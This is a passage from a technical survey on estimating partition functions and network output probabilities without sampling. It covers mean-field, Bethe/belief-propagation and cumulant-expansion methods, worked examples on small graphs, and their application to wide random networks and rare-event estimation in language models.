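Starting from $a=1$ and $b=0$, two steps produce

$$a=\frac14+\frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{2\pi}.$$

The exact formula has $\arcsin(v_1\cdot v_2)$ in place of $v_1\cdot v_2$. For two vectors 60° apart, the linear estimate is 0.330 and the true value is $1/3$. The linear estimate therefore depends on the weights and captures the pair correlations that make a typical volume differ from the average one.

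In general, the method has to decide which part of $g$ to keep. The factors still to come form a random function $f$ with a known distribution, and the estimate depends only on the average of $f(x)g(x)$. If the method discards a part $\delta$ of $g$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,\delta(x)]^2\big],$$

which is at most $\mathbb{E}_x[\delta(x)^2]$ times the largest eigenvalue of the kernel $\mathbb{E}_f[f(x)f(y)]$ among the directions discarded. The best choice is therefore to project $g$ onto the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

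For halfspaces, this kernel depends only on the angle between $x$ and $y$. As a result, its eigenfunctions come in groups by polynomial degree, with one eigenvalue for each group. The group of degree $d+1$ contains about $n^{d+1}/(d+1)!$ functions. All the eigenvalues together add up to $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, so each eigenvalue in that group is at most about

$$\frac{(d+1)!}{n^{d+1}}\,\mathbb{E}[f^2].$$

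The same bound covers all higher degrees, because their groups are even larger. Keeping degrees up to $d$ therefore gives an error in each step comparable to that of sampling $n^{d+1}$ inputs. The Center sets $d$ to the largest integer with $n^d\le1/\varepsilon^2$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ equal to one million, $d=2$, and the method tracks about half a million coefficients. The main difficulty was updating them fast enough, which the Center did by using Hermite polynomials, a basis suited to normally distributed inputs. For 3-SAT, the eigenfunctions are products of $\pm1$ variables, grouped by the number of variables in the product.

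The Center reports that the method roughly matches or outperforms sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random halfspaces and random #3-SAT, the problem of counting the solutions of a random 3-SAT formula. A different algorithm, based on simulating random walks, does the same for #3-SAT and also handles other products of functions that have few non-zero Fourier coefficients with random signs.

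The method is further behind on permanents of random 0/1 matrices. The permanent of a matrix is the sum, over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. If the entries are $-1$ and $1$, it is trivial to match sampling. The $n!$ products are uncorrelated, so their average has mean square $1/n!$, and answering 0 is as good as taking $n!$ samples. With entries 0 and 1, the products are positively correlated, so answering 0 no longer works. The difficulty is specific to mechanistic estimation, because Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda published an FPRAS in 2004 for the permanent of any matrix with non-negative entries.

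### Rare outputs and constraint density

The error criterion, which compares squared error with the variance of the output, is weak for rare outputs. An output of probability $p$ has variance about $p$, but the squared error of answering 0 is only $p^2$, so answering 0 meets the criterion until the budget $1/\varepsilon^2$ reaches about $1/p$. For 100 random halfspaces in 1,000 dimensions, always answering 0 still matches sampling with $10^{29}$ samples. Matching sampling therefore provides no multiplicative accuracy when the samples contain no instance of the output. The Center hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

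The guarantee does not depend on a critical constraint density (the number of halfspaces per dimension or clauses per variable), since none appears in the eigenvalue bound for a single projection. Each additional halfspace halves both the method's error bound and the squared error of sampling, so the comparison between them is the same on both sides of $k=2n$. Above $k=2n$ the volume is usually exactly 0, but the criterion does not require the estimator to detect this.

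Density does matter for relative accuracy on a typical instance. In the linear version, $b$ records earlier weight vectors until a later one is paired with them, so only one pair can be "open" at a time. The estimate therefore misses the joint effect of overlapping pairs, such as $v_1$ with $v_3$ and $v_2$ with $v_4$. Tracking polynomials of degree $d$ allows $d$ open pairs. If $k$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$, the variance $s^2$ of the combined pair effects is bounded, so a few pairs account for nearly all of the variation. A fixed degree is then enough for any constant relative accuracy.

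If $k$ is proportional to $n$, so is $s^2$. With $n=100{,}000$ and $k=10{,}000$, $s^2$ is about 200, so products of around 200 pairs account for most of the variance of $V$, and polynomials of any manageable degree miss most of them. This does not rule out a better mechanistic method, such as one that estimates $\log V$ directly. The Center's comparison with sampling does not break down results by density for either halfspaces or 3-SAT, so it does not show whether relative accuracy declines gradually or collapses at a critical density.

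## Mean-field and belief-propagation estimates

Physicists were estimating partition functions long before anyone proved when the task is hard. Two of their standard methods, the mean-field and Bethe estimates, turn the sum over configurations into an optimisation problem and then simplify it, without drawing any samples. The square (four-cycle) at $\lambda=1$, where $Z=7$, is small enough to compare them by hand.

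### Treating constraints as independent

The crudest estimate needs no optimisation. A random subset of the square's vertices satisfies any one edge constraint with probability $3/4$. If the four constraints were independent, the estimate would be

$$16\cdot\left(\tfrac34\right)^4\approx5.06.$$

This is too low because constraints that share a vertex help each other: if the shared vertex is empty, both hold. Five of the eight subsets of a three-vertex path are independent, so two neighbouring constraints both hold with probability $5/8$ instead of $9/16$. That is a factor of $10/9$. The square has four pairs of neighbouring edges, and its opposite edges are independent, so correcting for pairs gives

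$$16\cdot\left(\tfrac34\right)^4\left(\tfrac{10}{9}\right)^4\approx7.72.$$

This is too high, because it ignores how three or four constraints overlap.

### The variational formula

Let $w(x)$ be the weight of configuration $x$, and let $\mu$ be any probability distribution over configurations. Its entropy is $H(\mu)=-\sum_x\mu(x)\ln\mu(x)$, which measures how widely it spreads. Then

$$\ln Z=\max_\mu\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\ln w(x)]+H(\mu)\Big\}.$$

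The formula goes back to Gibbs, and Risteski (2016), in *How to calculate partition functions using convex programming hierarchies*, gives a short proof. Write $p(x)=w(x)/Z$ for the Gibbs distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $\mu$ is from $p$, is

$$\sum_x\mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)}=\ln Z-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\ln w(x)]-H(\mu).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\mu=p$. So no distribution exceeds $\ln Z$, and the Gibbs distribution reaches it.

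For the square at $\lambda=1$, every independent set has log-weight 0 and every other set has log-weight $-\infty$. The best distribution therefore maximizes entropy over the seven independent sets, so it is uniform and has entropy $\ln 7$.

The maximisation is no easier than the original sum, because a general distribution over subsets of $n$ vertices has $2^n-1$ free parameters. Mean-field and belief propagation reduce this number in different ways.

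### Mean field

The mean-field estimate maximizes only over distributions in which the vertices are independent. The maximum over a smaller set cannot be larger, so the estimate is always a lower bound on $Z$.

Let vertex $v$ be occupied with probability $m_v$. In the hard-core model, a distribution that ever occupies both ends of an edge scores $-\infty$, so at least one end of every edge must have $m_v=0$. The vertices that are ever occupied thus form an independent set $S$. The best choice for each of them is $m_v=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which gives $(1+\lambda)^{|S|}$. The mean-field estimate is therefore

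$$(1+\lambda)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest independent set. For the square at $\lambda=1$ this is $2^2=4$. The best distribution picks a random subset of $\{1,3\}$ and misses the sets $\{2\}$, $\{4\}$ and $\{2,4\}$.

The estimate improves at high fugacity. For the bipartite expander with 1,000 vertices on each side, $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda=50$, it equals $51^{1000}$, and the cluster expansion gives a $Z$ about 2.9 times as large. Most of the difference comes from the second phase, which a single product distribution leaves out. On general graphs, the estimate is hard to compute because finding $\alpha$ is NP-hard.

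The Ising model has no forbidden configurations, so the best product distribution can use every vertex. If $x_v$ is the average spin at $v$, the maximum satisfies the mean-field equations

$$x_v=\tanh\Big(\beta\sum_{u\sim v}x_u\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours of $v$. Each spin responds to the average of its neighbours and not to their actual values.

### The Bethe estimate and belief propagation

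On a tree, the probabilities at single vertices and across single edges determine the whole Gibbs distribution, and its entropy is

$$H=\sum_vH_v-\sum_{uv}\left(H_u+H_v-H_{uv}\right),$$

where $H_v$ is the entropy of one vertex and $H_{uv}$ is the joint entropy of the two ends of an edge. The bracket is the information that the two ends share. The Bethe estimate uses this formula on every graph, including graphs with cycles, where it is no longer exact. It maximises over "beliefs", which are proposed probabilities for each vertex and edge that only have to agree with each other where they overlap.

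The beliefs need not match any actual distribution. On a triangle, for example, they can give each edge exactly one occupied end, with each end equally likely. These beliefs agree at every vertex, but no subset of the triangle's vertices contains exactly one end of every edge. The Bethe estimate can therefore exceed $Z$.

In the hard-core model, the belief $m_v$ at each vertex fixes the edge beliefs. The ends of edge $uv$ are never both occupied, $u$ alone is occupied with probability $m_u$, $v$ alone with probability $m_v$, and both are empty with probability $1-m_u-m_v$. Setting the derivative with respect to $m_v$ to zero gives

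$$\frac{m_v}{1-m_v}=\lambda\prod_{u\sim v}\frac{1-m_u-m_v}{1-m_v}.$$

Each factor on the right is the probability that $u$ is empty given that $v$ is empty. Let $R_{u\to v}=m_u/(1-m_u-m_v)$ be the odds that $u$ is occupied given that $v$ is empty, so that the factor equals $1/(1+R_{u\to v})$. If we take the same equation at $u$ and divide out the factor that belongs to $v$, we get

$$R_{u\to v}=\lambda\prod_{w\sim u,\;w\ne v}\frac{1}{1+R_{w\to u}}.$$

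Belief propagation applies the tree recursion with one number, called a message, for each direction of each edge. It starts from arbitrary messages and updates them all repeatedly. If they stop changing, they give a stationary point of the Bethe problem. Ruozzi (2012), in *The Bethe Partition Function of Log-supermodular Graphical Models*, notes that this correspondence holds generally. *Loop Calculus for Non-Binary Alphabets using Concepts from Information Geometry* (2013) points out that convergence is not guaranteed and that a fixed point need not be the best stationary point.

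By symmetry, all the messages on the square are equal at $\lambda=1$, so $R=1/(1+R)$ and $R\approx0.618$. This gives $m=R/(1+2R)\approx0.276$, compared with the true value of $2/7\approx0.286$. The entropies are $H_v\approx0.590$ and $H_{uv}\approx1.071$. With four vertices and four edges,

$$\ln Z_{\text{Bethe}}=4H_v-4(2H_v-H_{uv})=4(H_{uv}-H_v)\approx1.925,$$

so the estimate is $e^{1.925}\approx6.85$, which is the fourth power of the golden ratio, 1.618.

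The table compares the estimates on the square and on a ring of 100 vertices. The ring column gives each estimate as a multiple of the true $Z$.

| Estimate | Square, $\lambda=1$ | Square, $\lambda=10$ | Ring of 100, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent constraints | 5.06 | 13.3 | 1/1,950 |
| Corrected for neighbouring pairs | 7.72 | 1,514 | 19 |
| Mean field | 4 | 121 | 1/705,000 |
| Bethe | 6.85 | 187.7 | 1.000 |
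| True value | 7 | 241 | 1 |

The pair correction, which looks harmless at $\lambda=1$, overshoots by a factor of six at $\lambda=10$.

On a ring of $n$ vertices at $\lambda=1$, the true count is $1.618^n+(-0.618)^n$. The Bethe estimate is the first term alone, so

$$\frac{Z}{Z_{\text{Bethe}}}=1+(-0.382)^n.$$

The number $-0.382$ is the slope of the tree recursion at its fixed point, so the correction is the influence that travels all the way around the ring. For $n=4$ the correction is 2.1%, which accounts for the gap between the Bethe estimate of 6.85 and the true value of 7. For a triangle it is negative, so the Bethe estimate of 4.24 is above the true value of 4.

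*MCMC assisted by Belief Propagation* (2016) describes the general version, called the loop series, which expresses $Z/Z_{\text{Bethe}}$ as a sum over subgraphs in which every vertex has at least two neighbours. A ring has only one such subgraph, but most graphs have exponentially many. For the Ising model without a field, the loop series around the fixed point with no preferred spin is the sum over even edge subsets that Jerrum and Sinclair used.

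### When mean field is accurate

Mean field works best when each variable interacts weakly with many others. An Ising edge of strength $J$ contributes an average factor of $\cosh J\approx e^{J^2/2}$ when its two spins are independent and unbiased, but mean field counts it as 1. If each of $n$ vertices has $d$ neighbours and every edge has strength $\beta/d$, the total loss in $\ln Z$ is about

$$\frac{nd}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta^2}{2d^2}=\frac{n\beta^2}{4d}.$$

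*Fluctuations in Mean-Field Ising models* (2020) proves an error bound of the same order, $n/d$, for regular graphs. In the Curie–Weiss model, which is the complete graph with strength $\beta/n$ for each pair, the error in $\ln Z$ does not grow with $n$. At $\beta=0.5$, the true $Z$ is about 1.10 times the mean-field estimate for large $n$.

Jain, Koehler and Mossel (2018), in *The Mean-Field Approximation*, proved a bound for every Ising model. Let $J$ be the symmetric matrix that holds half of each edge's strength in each of its two entries, and let $\|J\|$ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gap between $\ln Z$ and its mean-field estimate is at most

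$$200\,n^{2/3}\|J\|^{2/3}\ln^{1/3}(n\|J\|+e).$$

For the complete graph, this bound is small compared with $n$ when $n$ is large enough, but the constant matters. At $\beta=1$ the bound is useless for a million spins, where it allows an error of about 3 per spin, and it drops to about 0.04 per spin only at $10^{12}$ spins. Jain and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors, even with mixtures of a bounded number of product distributions.

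The bound is uninformative for graphs of fixed degree with edges of fixed strength, because $\|J\|$ is then proportional to $\sqrt n$ and the bound is at least of order $n$. It is also uninformative for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, even though every pair of spins interacts, because the couplings have size $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$. Mean field does fail on this model. For $\beta<1/2$ the best product distribution is uniform, so the estimate of $\ln Z$ is $n\ln 2$, and the true value is larger by about $\beta^2/4$ per spin. With 1,000 spins and $\beta=0.4$, mean field underestimates $Z$ by a factor of about $e^{40}$.

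Risteski gets a guarantee for dense models by improving the entropy term. The method fixes the states of a small set $S$ of vertices and treats the rest as independent given those states. By the chain rule for entropy,

$$H(\mu)\le H(\mu_S)+\sum_{i\notin S}H(\mu_i\mid\mu_S).$$

On the square, the method with $S=\{1,3\}$ returns the exact value, 7, because vertices 2 and 4 are independent once the states of 1 and 3 are fixed. In general, it optimises over beliefs about small groups of vertices and produces an upper bound on $\ln Z$. For a dense Ising model, in which no single interaction is much stronger than the average, Risteski proves that the error is at most $\varepsilon$ times the total interaction strength. The running time is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $\varepsilon$ and density.

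The mean-field estimate can also be hard to compute. The usual method is to iterate the mean-field equations. Jain and colleagues prove that this converges quickly to the best solution if the strengths of the interactions at each spin add up to less than 1. Otherwise, the equations can have several solutions. In the Curie–Weiss model at $\beta=1.5$, the equation $x=\tanh(1.5x)$ has solutions at 0 and $\pm0.859$. The solution at 0 gives an estimate of 0.693 for $\ln Z$ per spin, and the other two give 0.808. For 1,000 spins, the estimate of $Z$ from the solution at 0 is therefore about $10^{50}$ times smaller than the estimate from the other two. An iteration that starts at exactly 0 stays there. For ferromagnets with a uniform field, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best solution. For general Ising models, Jain and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to approximate either $\ln Z$ or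 its mean-field estimate to within $(n\|J\|)^{1-\delta}$, for any fixed $\delta>0$.

### When the Bethe estimate is accurate

Ruozzi proved that the Bethe estimate never exceeds $Z$ in attractive models, such as the ferromagnetic Ising model, in which neighbours tend to agree. The proof uses $k$-covers of the graph, which have $k$ copies of every vertex, joined so that each copy is adjacent to exactly one copy of each of the original vertex's neighbours. Pascal Vontobel had shown that the Bethe estimate is the limit, for large $k$, of the $k$-th root of the average partition function of all $k$-covers. Ruozzi showed that no $k$-cover of an attractive model has a partition function above $Z^k$.

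The 2-covers of the square are a pair of separate squares, with $7^2=49$ independent sets, and a ring of eight vertices, with 47. Their average is 48, whose square root is 6.93, and larger covers bring the value down to 6.85. The hard-core model is not attractive, but on a bipartite graph Ruozzi makes it attractive by swapping "occupied" and "empty" on one side. This does not work for a triangle, which is not bipartite. Its 2-covers are a pair of triangles, with 16 independent sets, and a hexagon, with 18, so the values rise from 4 towards 4.24.

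Every fixed point of belief propagation on a bipartite graph therefore gives a lower bound on $Z$, and the largest is the best, but a lower bound can still be far from $Z$. The permanent of a 0/1 matrix counts the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph, the ways to pair every vertex with a neighbour. The square has two perfect matchings, but its Bethe estimate is 1. Nima Anari and Alireza Rezaei proved that for $n\times n$ matrices with non-negative entries, the estimate is too low by at most a factor of $2^{n/2}$, which the square attains. *Optimal girth-dependent bounds for the Bethe approximation of the permanent* (2026) studies how the error depends on the girth, the length of the shortest cycle.

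Girth also appears in the main guarantee for the hard-core model. *Convergence of MCMC and Loopy BP in the Tree Uniqueness Region* (Efthymiou, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) proves that belief propagation estimates the probability that a vertex is occupied, given that a chosen neighbour is empty, to within a relative error $\varepsilon$. The result holds for fugacities below $(1-\delta)\lambda_c$ on graphs with girth at least 6 and maximum degree above a constant that depends on $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. The number of rounds also depends only on $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, and each round takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

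This guarantee doesn't make belief propagation an FPRAS, since small errors at $n$ vertices can add up to a large error in $\ln Z$. To approximate $Z$ itself, Efthymiou and colleagues use samples from Glauber dynamics on graphs of girth at least 7. *Discrete geometric analysis of message passing algorithm on graphs* (2010) describes a stronger result for counting independent sets, in which the relative error of the Bethe estimate vanishes as the graph grows, provided the girth is above $8\Delta\log_2n$. But a graph in which every vertex has at least three neighbours has girth at most about $2\log_2n$, so the result covers only graphs with long chains of vertices with two neighbours each, like the ring.

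If the graph has many short cycles, belief propagation can fail even when $\lambda$ is far below the threshold. One example is a graph made of 250 separate copies of the complete graph on four vertices, with $\lambda=1$, $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda_c=4$. Each copy has five independent sets, but the Bethe estimate is 5.71 per copy. Belief propagation converges, but its estimate for the whole graph is too high by a factor of about $10^{14}$. The fixed leaves in Weitz's tree prevent this error.

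When short cycles are absent, the local calculation gives $\ln Z$ per vertex correctly. On a $\Delta$-regular graph with all messages equal to $R$, the Bethe estimate is the $n$-th power of

$$\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{(1+R)^\Delta}\right)\left(\frac{(1+R)^2}{1+2R}\right)^{\Delta/2}.$$

For $\Delta=4$ and $\lambda=1$, $R\approx0.380$ and the expression is 1.494. *Counting without sampling* (Bandyopadhyay and Gamarnik, 2006) proved that every 4-regular graph of large girth has approximately $1.494^n$ independent sets. *Factor models on locally tree-like graphs* (Dembo, Montanari and Sun, 2011) proved the Bethe formula more generally for graphs that look like trees around most vertices, provided distant boundary conditions have no influence on the limiting tree.

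### Several fixed points above the threshold

Above $\lambda_c$ the same local equations have more than one solution. Take $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda=5$. Setting all the messages equal gives $R\approx1.116$ and an estimate of $2.491^n$. On a bipartite graph, the messages can also be 2.618 from one side and 0.382 from the other, or the reverse. These are the two phases that Sly's gadget uses to store a bit. Both of these fixed points give

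$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda-1}}\right)^n=2.5^n.$$

Sly and Sun prove that there are exactly three fixed points of this kind above $\lambda_c$, which merge into one at $\lambda_c$. They also prove that the asymmetric fixed points give the correct value of $\ln Z$ per vertex at every fugacity on bipartite graphs that look like the regular tree around most vertices. On other graphs that look like the tree, those fixed points give only an upper bound.

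This upper bound can be too high for random 3-regular graphs, which are almost never bipartite. The average of $Z$ over these graphs is $2.491^n$, up to subexponential factors, because calculating the average gives the same formula as the symmetric Bethe estimate. Few graphs can have a $Z$ far above the average, so almost all have $Z$ at most about $2.491^n$. For 20,000 vertices, the values for bipartite and non-bipartite graphs differ by a factor of about $10^{31}$.

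A typical vertex has the same tree-shaped neighbourhood in both kinds of graph. An estimator that adds up contributions from small neighbourhoods therefore gives nearly the same answer for both, and at least one answer will be wrong. Choosing the right fixed point requires a global fact about the graph, namely whether it is bipartite.

In Sly's joined graph, every pattern of phases corresponds to a candidate solution of the local equations, and finding the one with the largest weight means solving Max-Cut.

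Belief propagation can fail to find the right fixed point. If all its messages start equal on any 3-regular graph at $\lambda=5$, they keep alternating between values near 2.618 and 0.382. Averaging each update with the previous value can stop the oscillation, but the messages then converge to the symmetric fixed point, which is wrong for bipartite graphs.

The symmetric fixed point is also wrong for random 3-regular graphs at very high fugacity. Above $\lambda\approx245$, it predicts that more than 45.9% of the vertices are occupied. The average number of independent sets that large is below one, so the estimate counts sets that almost no graph has. Dembo and colleagues report that physicists expect an elaborate hierarchy of phases in this regime on non-bipartite graphs, and that no formula for $\ln Z$ per vertex was known, even a heuristic one.

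### Attempts on neural networks

With fair bits, the edge-unit network for the square fires with probability 0.4375. Mean field gives an estimate of 0.25 for this probability, treating the hidden units as independent gives 0.316, and the Bethe estimate is 0.428. Each hidden unit has only two inputs and depends strongly on both, and mean field does badly in such sparse, strongly coupled networks.

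Wide random networks are at the other extreme, since every unit has many inputs with small weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) traces a line of related methods back to Frey and Hinton (1999), who gave formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU unit with a Gaussian input. Gast and Roth (2018) passed means and variances through a network layer by layer and ignored the covariances between units, which amounts to a mean-field assumption. The simplest method that Wu and colleagues study tracks each unit's mean and each layer's total variance. For random networks of fixed depth, its mean squared error falls in proportion to one over the width. Their more accurate methods add covariances and higher cumulants.

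In trained language models, independence assumptions have had mixed results. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition rescales the activations just before the model's output so that their components are uncorrelated, splits each activation into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, and treats the two parts as independent. Combining every first part with every remainder turns $n$ observed activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, which can include events that never occurred in the sample. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. In tests on models with one, two and four layers, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that the method tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events. A sampling method without the independence assumption had a smaller error in log probability on the one- and four-layer models and nearly the same error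 on the two-layer model. Because the decomposition tends to overestimate, it could still do better under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more.

Wu and Hilton also use independence in a safer way. One of their importance-sampling methods chooses each input token independently from a distribution that favours the rare output, then reweights the results to correct for the change of distribution. In principle, this removes the bias if the new distribution can produce every input that matters. The square's mean-field distribution, which gives random subsets of $\{1,3\}$, fails this condition. If we sample from it and reweight, every sample gives an estimate of exactly 4, so we can't tell from the samples that three sets are missing. The zero estimates that some methods give for the rarest outputs of language models are an extreme case of the same problem.

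## Cumulant estimates, from magnets to neural networks

Mean field ignores how variables depend on one another, and the Bethe estimate keeps only the dependence that a tree would have. Cumulants correct for dependence one order at a time, first for pairs of variables, then triples, then larger groups, so the calculation can stop at whatever order the available compute allows. Physicists have long expanded $\log Z$ in this way, and the same idea gives the best estimates known for wide random neural networks.

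### The partition formula

The joint cumulants of some random variables are the numbers $\kappa(\dots)$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2\cdots X_k]=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa(X_s:s\in S)$$

for every choice of the variables. The sum runs over all partitions $\pi$, which are the ways of dividing the $k$ variables into groups. With one variable, the formula says that $\kappa(X)$ is the mean. With two, it says that $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance. With three, solving the formula for $\kappa(X,Y,Z)$ gives the average product of the deviations from the means:

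$$\kappa(X,Y,Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big],$$

where $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$ are the three means.

A joint cumulant is zero if some of its variables are independent of the rest.

The four-cycle at $\lambda=1$ shows how the orders add up. Pick a random subset of the vertices, and let $X_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ does not have both its ends in the subset and 0 otherwise. Each $X_e$ has mean $3/4$. Neighbouring edges have covariance $1/16$, opposite edges have covariance 0, and any three edges have third cumulant $-1/64$. If we set all cumulants above a chosen order to zero and multiply the resulting probability by 16, we get these estimates of $Z$:

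| Highest order kept | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent constraints) | 5.06 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 7.44 | 270 |
| 3 | 6.69 | 213 |
| 4 (exact) | 7 | 241 |

At $\lambda=10$ the second-order estimate is 12% too high, whereas multiplying in a correction for each neighbouring pair gave 1,514.

For a single variable repeated $k$ times, write $\kappa_k(X)$. These numbers are also the coefficients in

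$$\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}]=\sum_{k\ge1}\kappa_k(X)\,\frac{t^k}{k!}.$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the left side is $\mu t+\sigma^2t^2/2$, so all cumulants of order three and above vanish.

### Expanding log Z in the interaction strength

In the Ising model, let $S$ be the sum of $\sigma\sigma'$ over all edges, which physicists call the energy, apart from its sign. The partition function is the sum of $e^{\beta S}$ over all $2^n$ configurations. Dividing by $2^n$ turns this sum into an average over independent random spins, so $Z=2^n\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta S}]$ and

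$$\ln Z=n\ln2+\sum_{k\ge1}\kappa_k(S)\,\frac{\beta^k}{k!}.$$

Physicists call this a high-temperature series because $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. On a graph with $m$ edges, $\kappa_1(S)=0$, $\kappa_2(S)=m$, and $\kappa_3(S)$ is six times the number of triangles. In general, only connected groups of at most $k$ edges contribute to $\kappa_k(S)$, because groups of edges that share no vertex are independent when the spins are random.

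In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the second-order term is about $\beta^2/4$ per spin, which is the amount the mean-field estimate missed for small $\beta$.

Two spins joined by one edge are enough to show where such a series fails. The four configurations give $Z=2e^{\beta}+2e^{-\beta}=4\cosh\beta$, and the product of two random spins has cumulants $\kappa_2=1$, $\kappa_4=-2$, $\kappa_6=16$ and $\kappa_8=-272$. Therefore

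$$\ln Z=\ln4+\frac{\beta^2}{2}-\frac{\beta^4}{12}+\frac{\beta^6}{45}-\frac{17\beta^8}{2520}+\cdots$$

Leaving out $\ln 4$ throughout, the sums after one to four terms at $\beta=1$ are 0.500, 0.417, 0.439 and 0.432, against a true value of 0.434. At $\beta=2$ they are 2.00, 0.67, 2.09 and 0.36, against a true value of 1.33. Further terms make the swings larger.

The series in $\beta$, like the hard-core series in $\lambda$, converges only out to the zero of $Z$ nearest the origin in the complex plane. For the two spins, the nearest zeros are those of $\cosh\beta$ at $\pm i\pi/2$, so the radius of convergence is $\pi/2\approx1.57$, although nothing unusual happens to the spins themselves between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$. For the square, $Z=0$ when $\cosh4\beta=-3$, and the radius is about 0.90.

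A better variable can remove the problem. With $t=\tanh\beta$, the two-spin series becomes

$$\ln Z=\ln4+\frac{t^2}{2}+\frac{t^4}{4}+\frac{t^6}{6}+\cdots,$$

which converges for every real $\beta$. Barvinok's interpolation uses the same trick for the hard-core model. There the plain series in $\lambda$ is sure to converge on every graph of maximum degree 6 only up to $\lambda^*=0.067$, far below the threshold of 0.763.

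A phase transition is a more serious obstacle, because the zeros then approach the real axis itself. In the Curie–Weiss model, where every pair of spins interacts with strength $\beta/n$, the series for large $n$ tends to

$$\ln Z=n\ln2+\frac{\beta^2}{4}+\frac{\beta^3}{6}+\frac{\beta^4}{8}+\cdots=n\ln2-\frac{\beta}{2}-\frac12\ln(1-\beta).$$

This series converges only up to $\beta=1$, where the phase transition occurs. Each term stays bounded as $n$ grows, so any fixed number of terms gives $\ln2$ per spin. Above $\beta=1$ this is an underestimate, the same one the mean-field solution at 0 gives. In the large-$n$ limit, $\ln Z$ per spin is constant below $\beta=1$ and rises above it. It would be smooth at $\beta=1$ if some complex region around that point stayed free of zeros of $Z$ as $n$ grew, so zeros must approach $\beta=1$.

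### Propagating cumulants through a computation

A neural network computes its output in steps, and an estimator can follow the cumulants from one step to the next, even though the network has no parameter like $\beta$ that turns on all its interactions at once. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced cumulant propagation for circuits that add and multiply independent standard normal inputs.

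Their simplest version tracks only means and assumes the mean of a product is the product of the means, which gives 0 for the mean of $z^2$ instead of 1. Covariance propagation also tracks the covariance of every pair of intermediate values, so it gets the mean of a product right if the covariance of the two factors is right. For example, it gives the correct mean of 1 for $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, while tracking only means gives 0. To find the product's covariance with a third value, covariance propagation assumes that the two factors and the third value are jointly Gaussian. Cumulant propagation extends this to higher orders, using the partition formula and setting untracked cumulants to zero.

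This default can lead to impossible results. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of $X$ with $Y$ and of $Y$ with $Z$ are both 0.9, and the estimator has not computed the covariance of $X$ with $Z$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2]=6-3.6-3.6=-1.2,$$

although a square cannot have a negative average. The distribution with the highest entropy given the known covariances has a missing covariance of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, and the average becomes 0.42.

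At higher orders, tracking every cumulant of the chosen order does not guarantee consistent estimates. A variable with mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0 and fourth cumulant 100 has $\mathbb{E}[X^4]=103$, so $\mathbb{E}[X^6]$ must be at least $103^2=10{,}609$. Setting the fifth and sixth cumulants to zero gives 1,515, which is impossible. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to repair such cases in general without an exponential slowdown. They also point out that the method can give a yes-or-no circuit a probability below 0 or above 1.

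### Why wide random networks are suitable

Cumulants are most useful when the variables are nearly Gaussian. In a wide random network, the input to each unit is a sum of many terms with small, unrelated weights, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. In May 2026 Wu and colleagues showed how to use this to estimate the mean of each network output over the inputs, with the weights fixed. Their networks have $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, independent normal weights with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and standard normal inputs. Averaging over the weights as well would give 0 for every output, because the last layer's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative.

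Each layer involves two steps. The first multiplies the activations $X$ of one layer by the weight matrix $W$ to give the inputs $Z=WX$ of the next. Cumulants are linear in each of their variables, so

$$\kappa(Z_{i_1},\dots,Z_{i_r})=\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_r}W_{i_1j_1}\cdots W_{i_rj_r}\,\kappa(X_{j_1},\dots,X_{j_r}).$$

This step adds no error of its own. Multiplying in one copy of $W$ at a time takes about $n^{r+1}$ operations.

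The second step applies the activation function $\phi$, such as ReLU, to each $Z_i$. Wu and colleagues expand $\phi$ in Hermite polynomials, using a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as $Z_i$. The $k$-th coefficient, $\hat\phi_k$, is the average of the $k$-th derivative of $\phi$ under that Gaussian. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are jointly Gaussian, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)]=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_k^{(i)}\,\hat\phi_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k.$$

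A more general formula covers higher cumulants and nearly Gaussian inputs. It sums over all connected diagrams that join the variables, much like the cluster expansions of statistical physics.

The estimator chooses a maximum order $K$ and, apart from the two adjustments below, drops all higher cumulants. How much it loses depends on their size, which Wu and colleagues worked out for $Z$ when $n$ is large:

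| Cumulant of the inputs to a layer | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Variance of one unit | 1 |
| Covariance of two different units | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Any third cumulant | $n^{-1}$ |
| Fourth cumulant of two units, each appearing twice | $n^{-1}$ |
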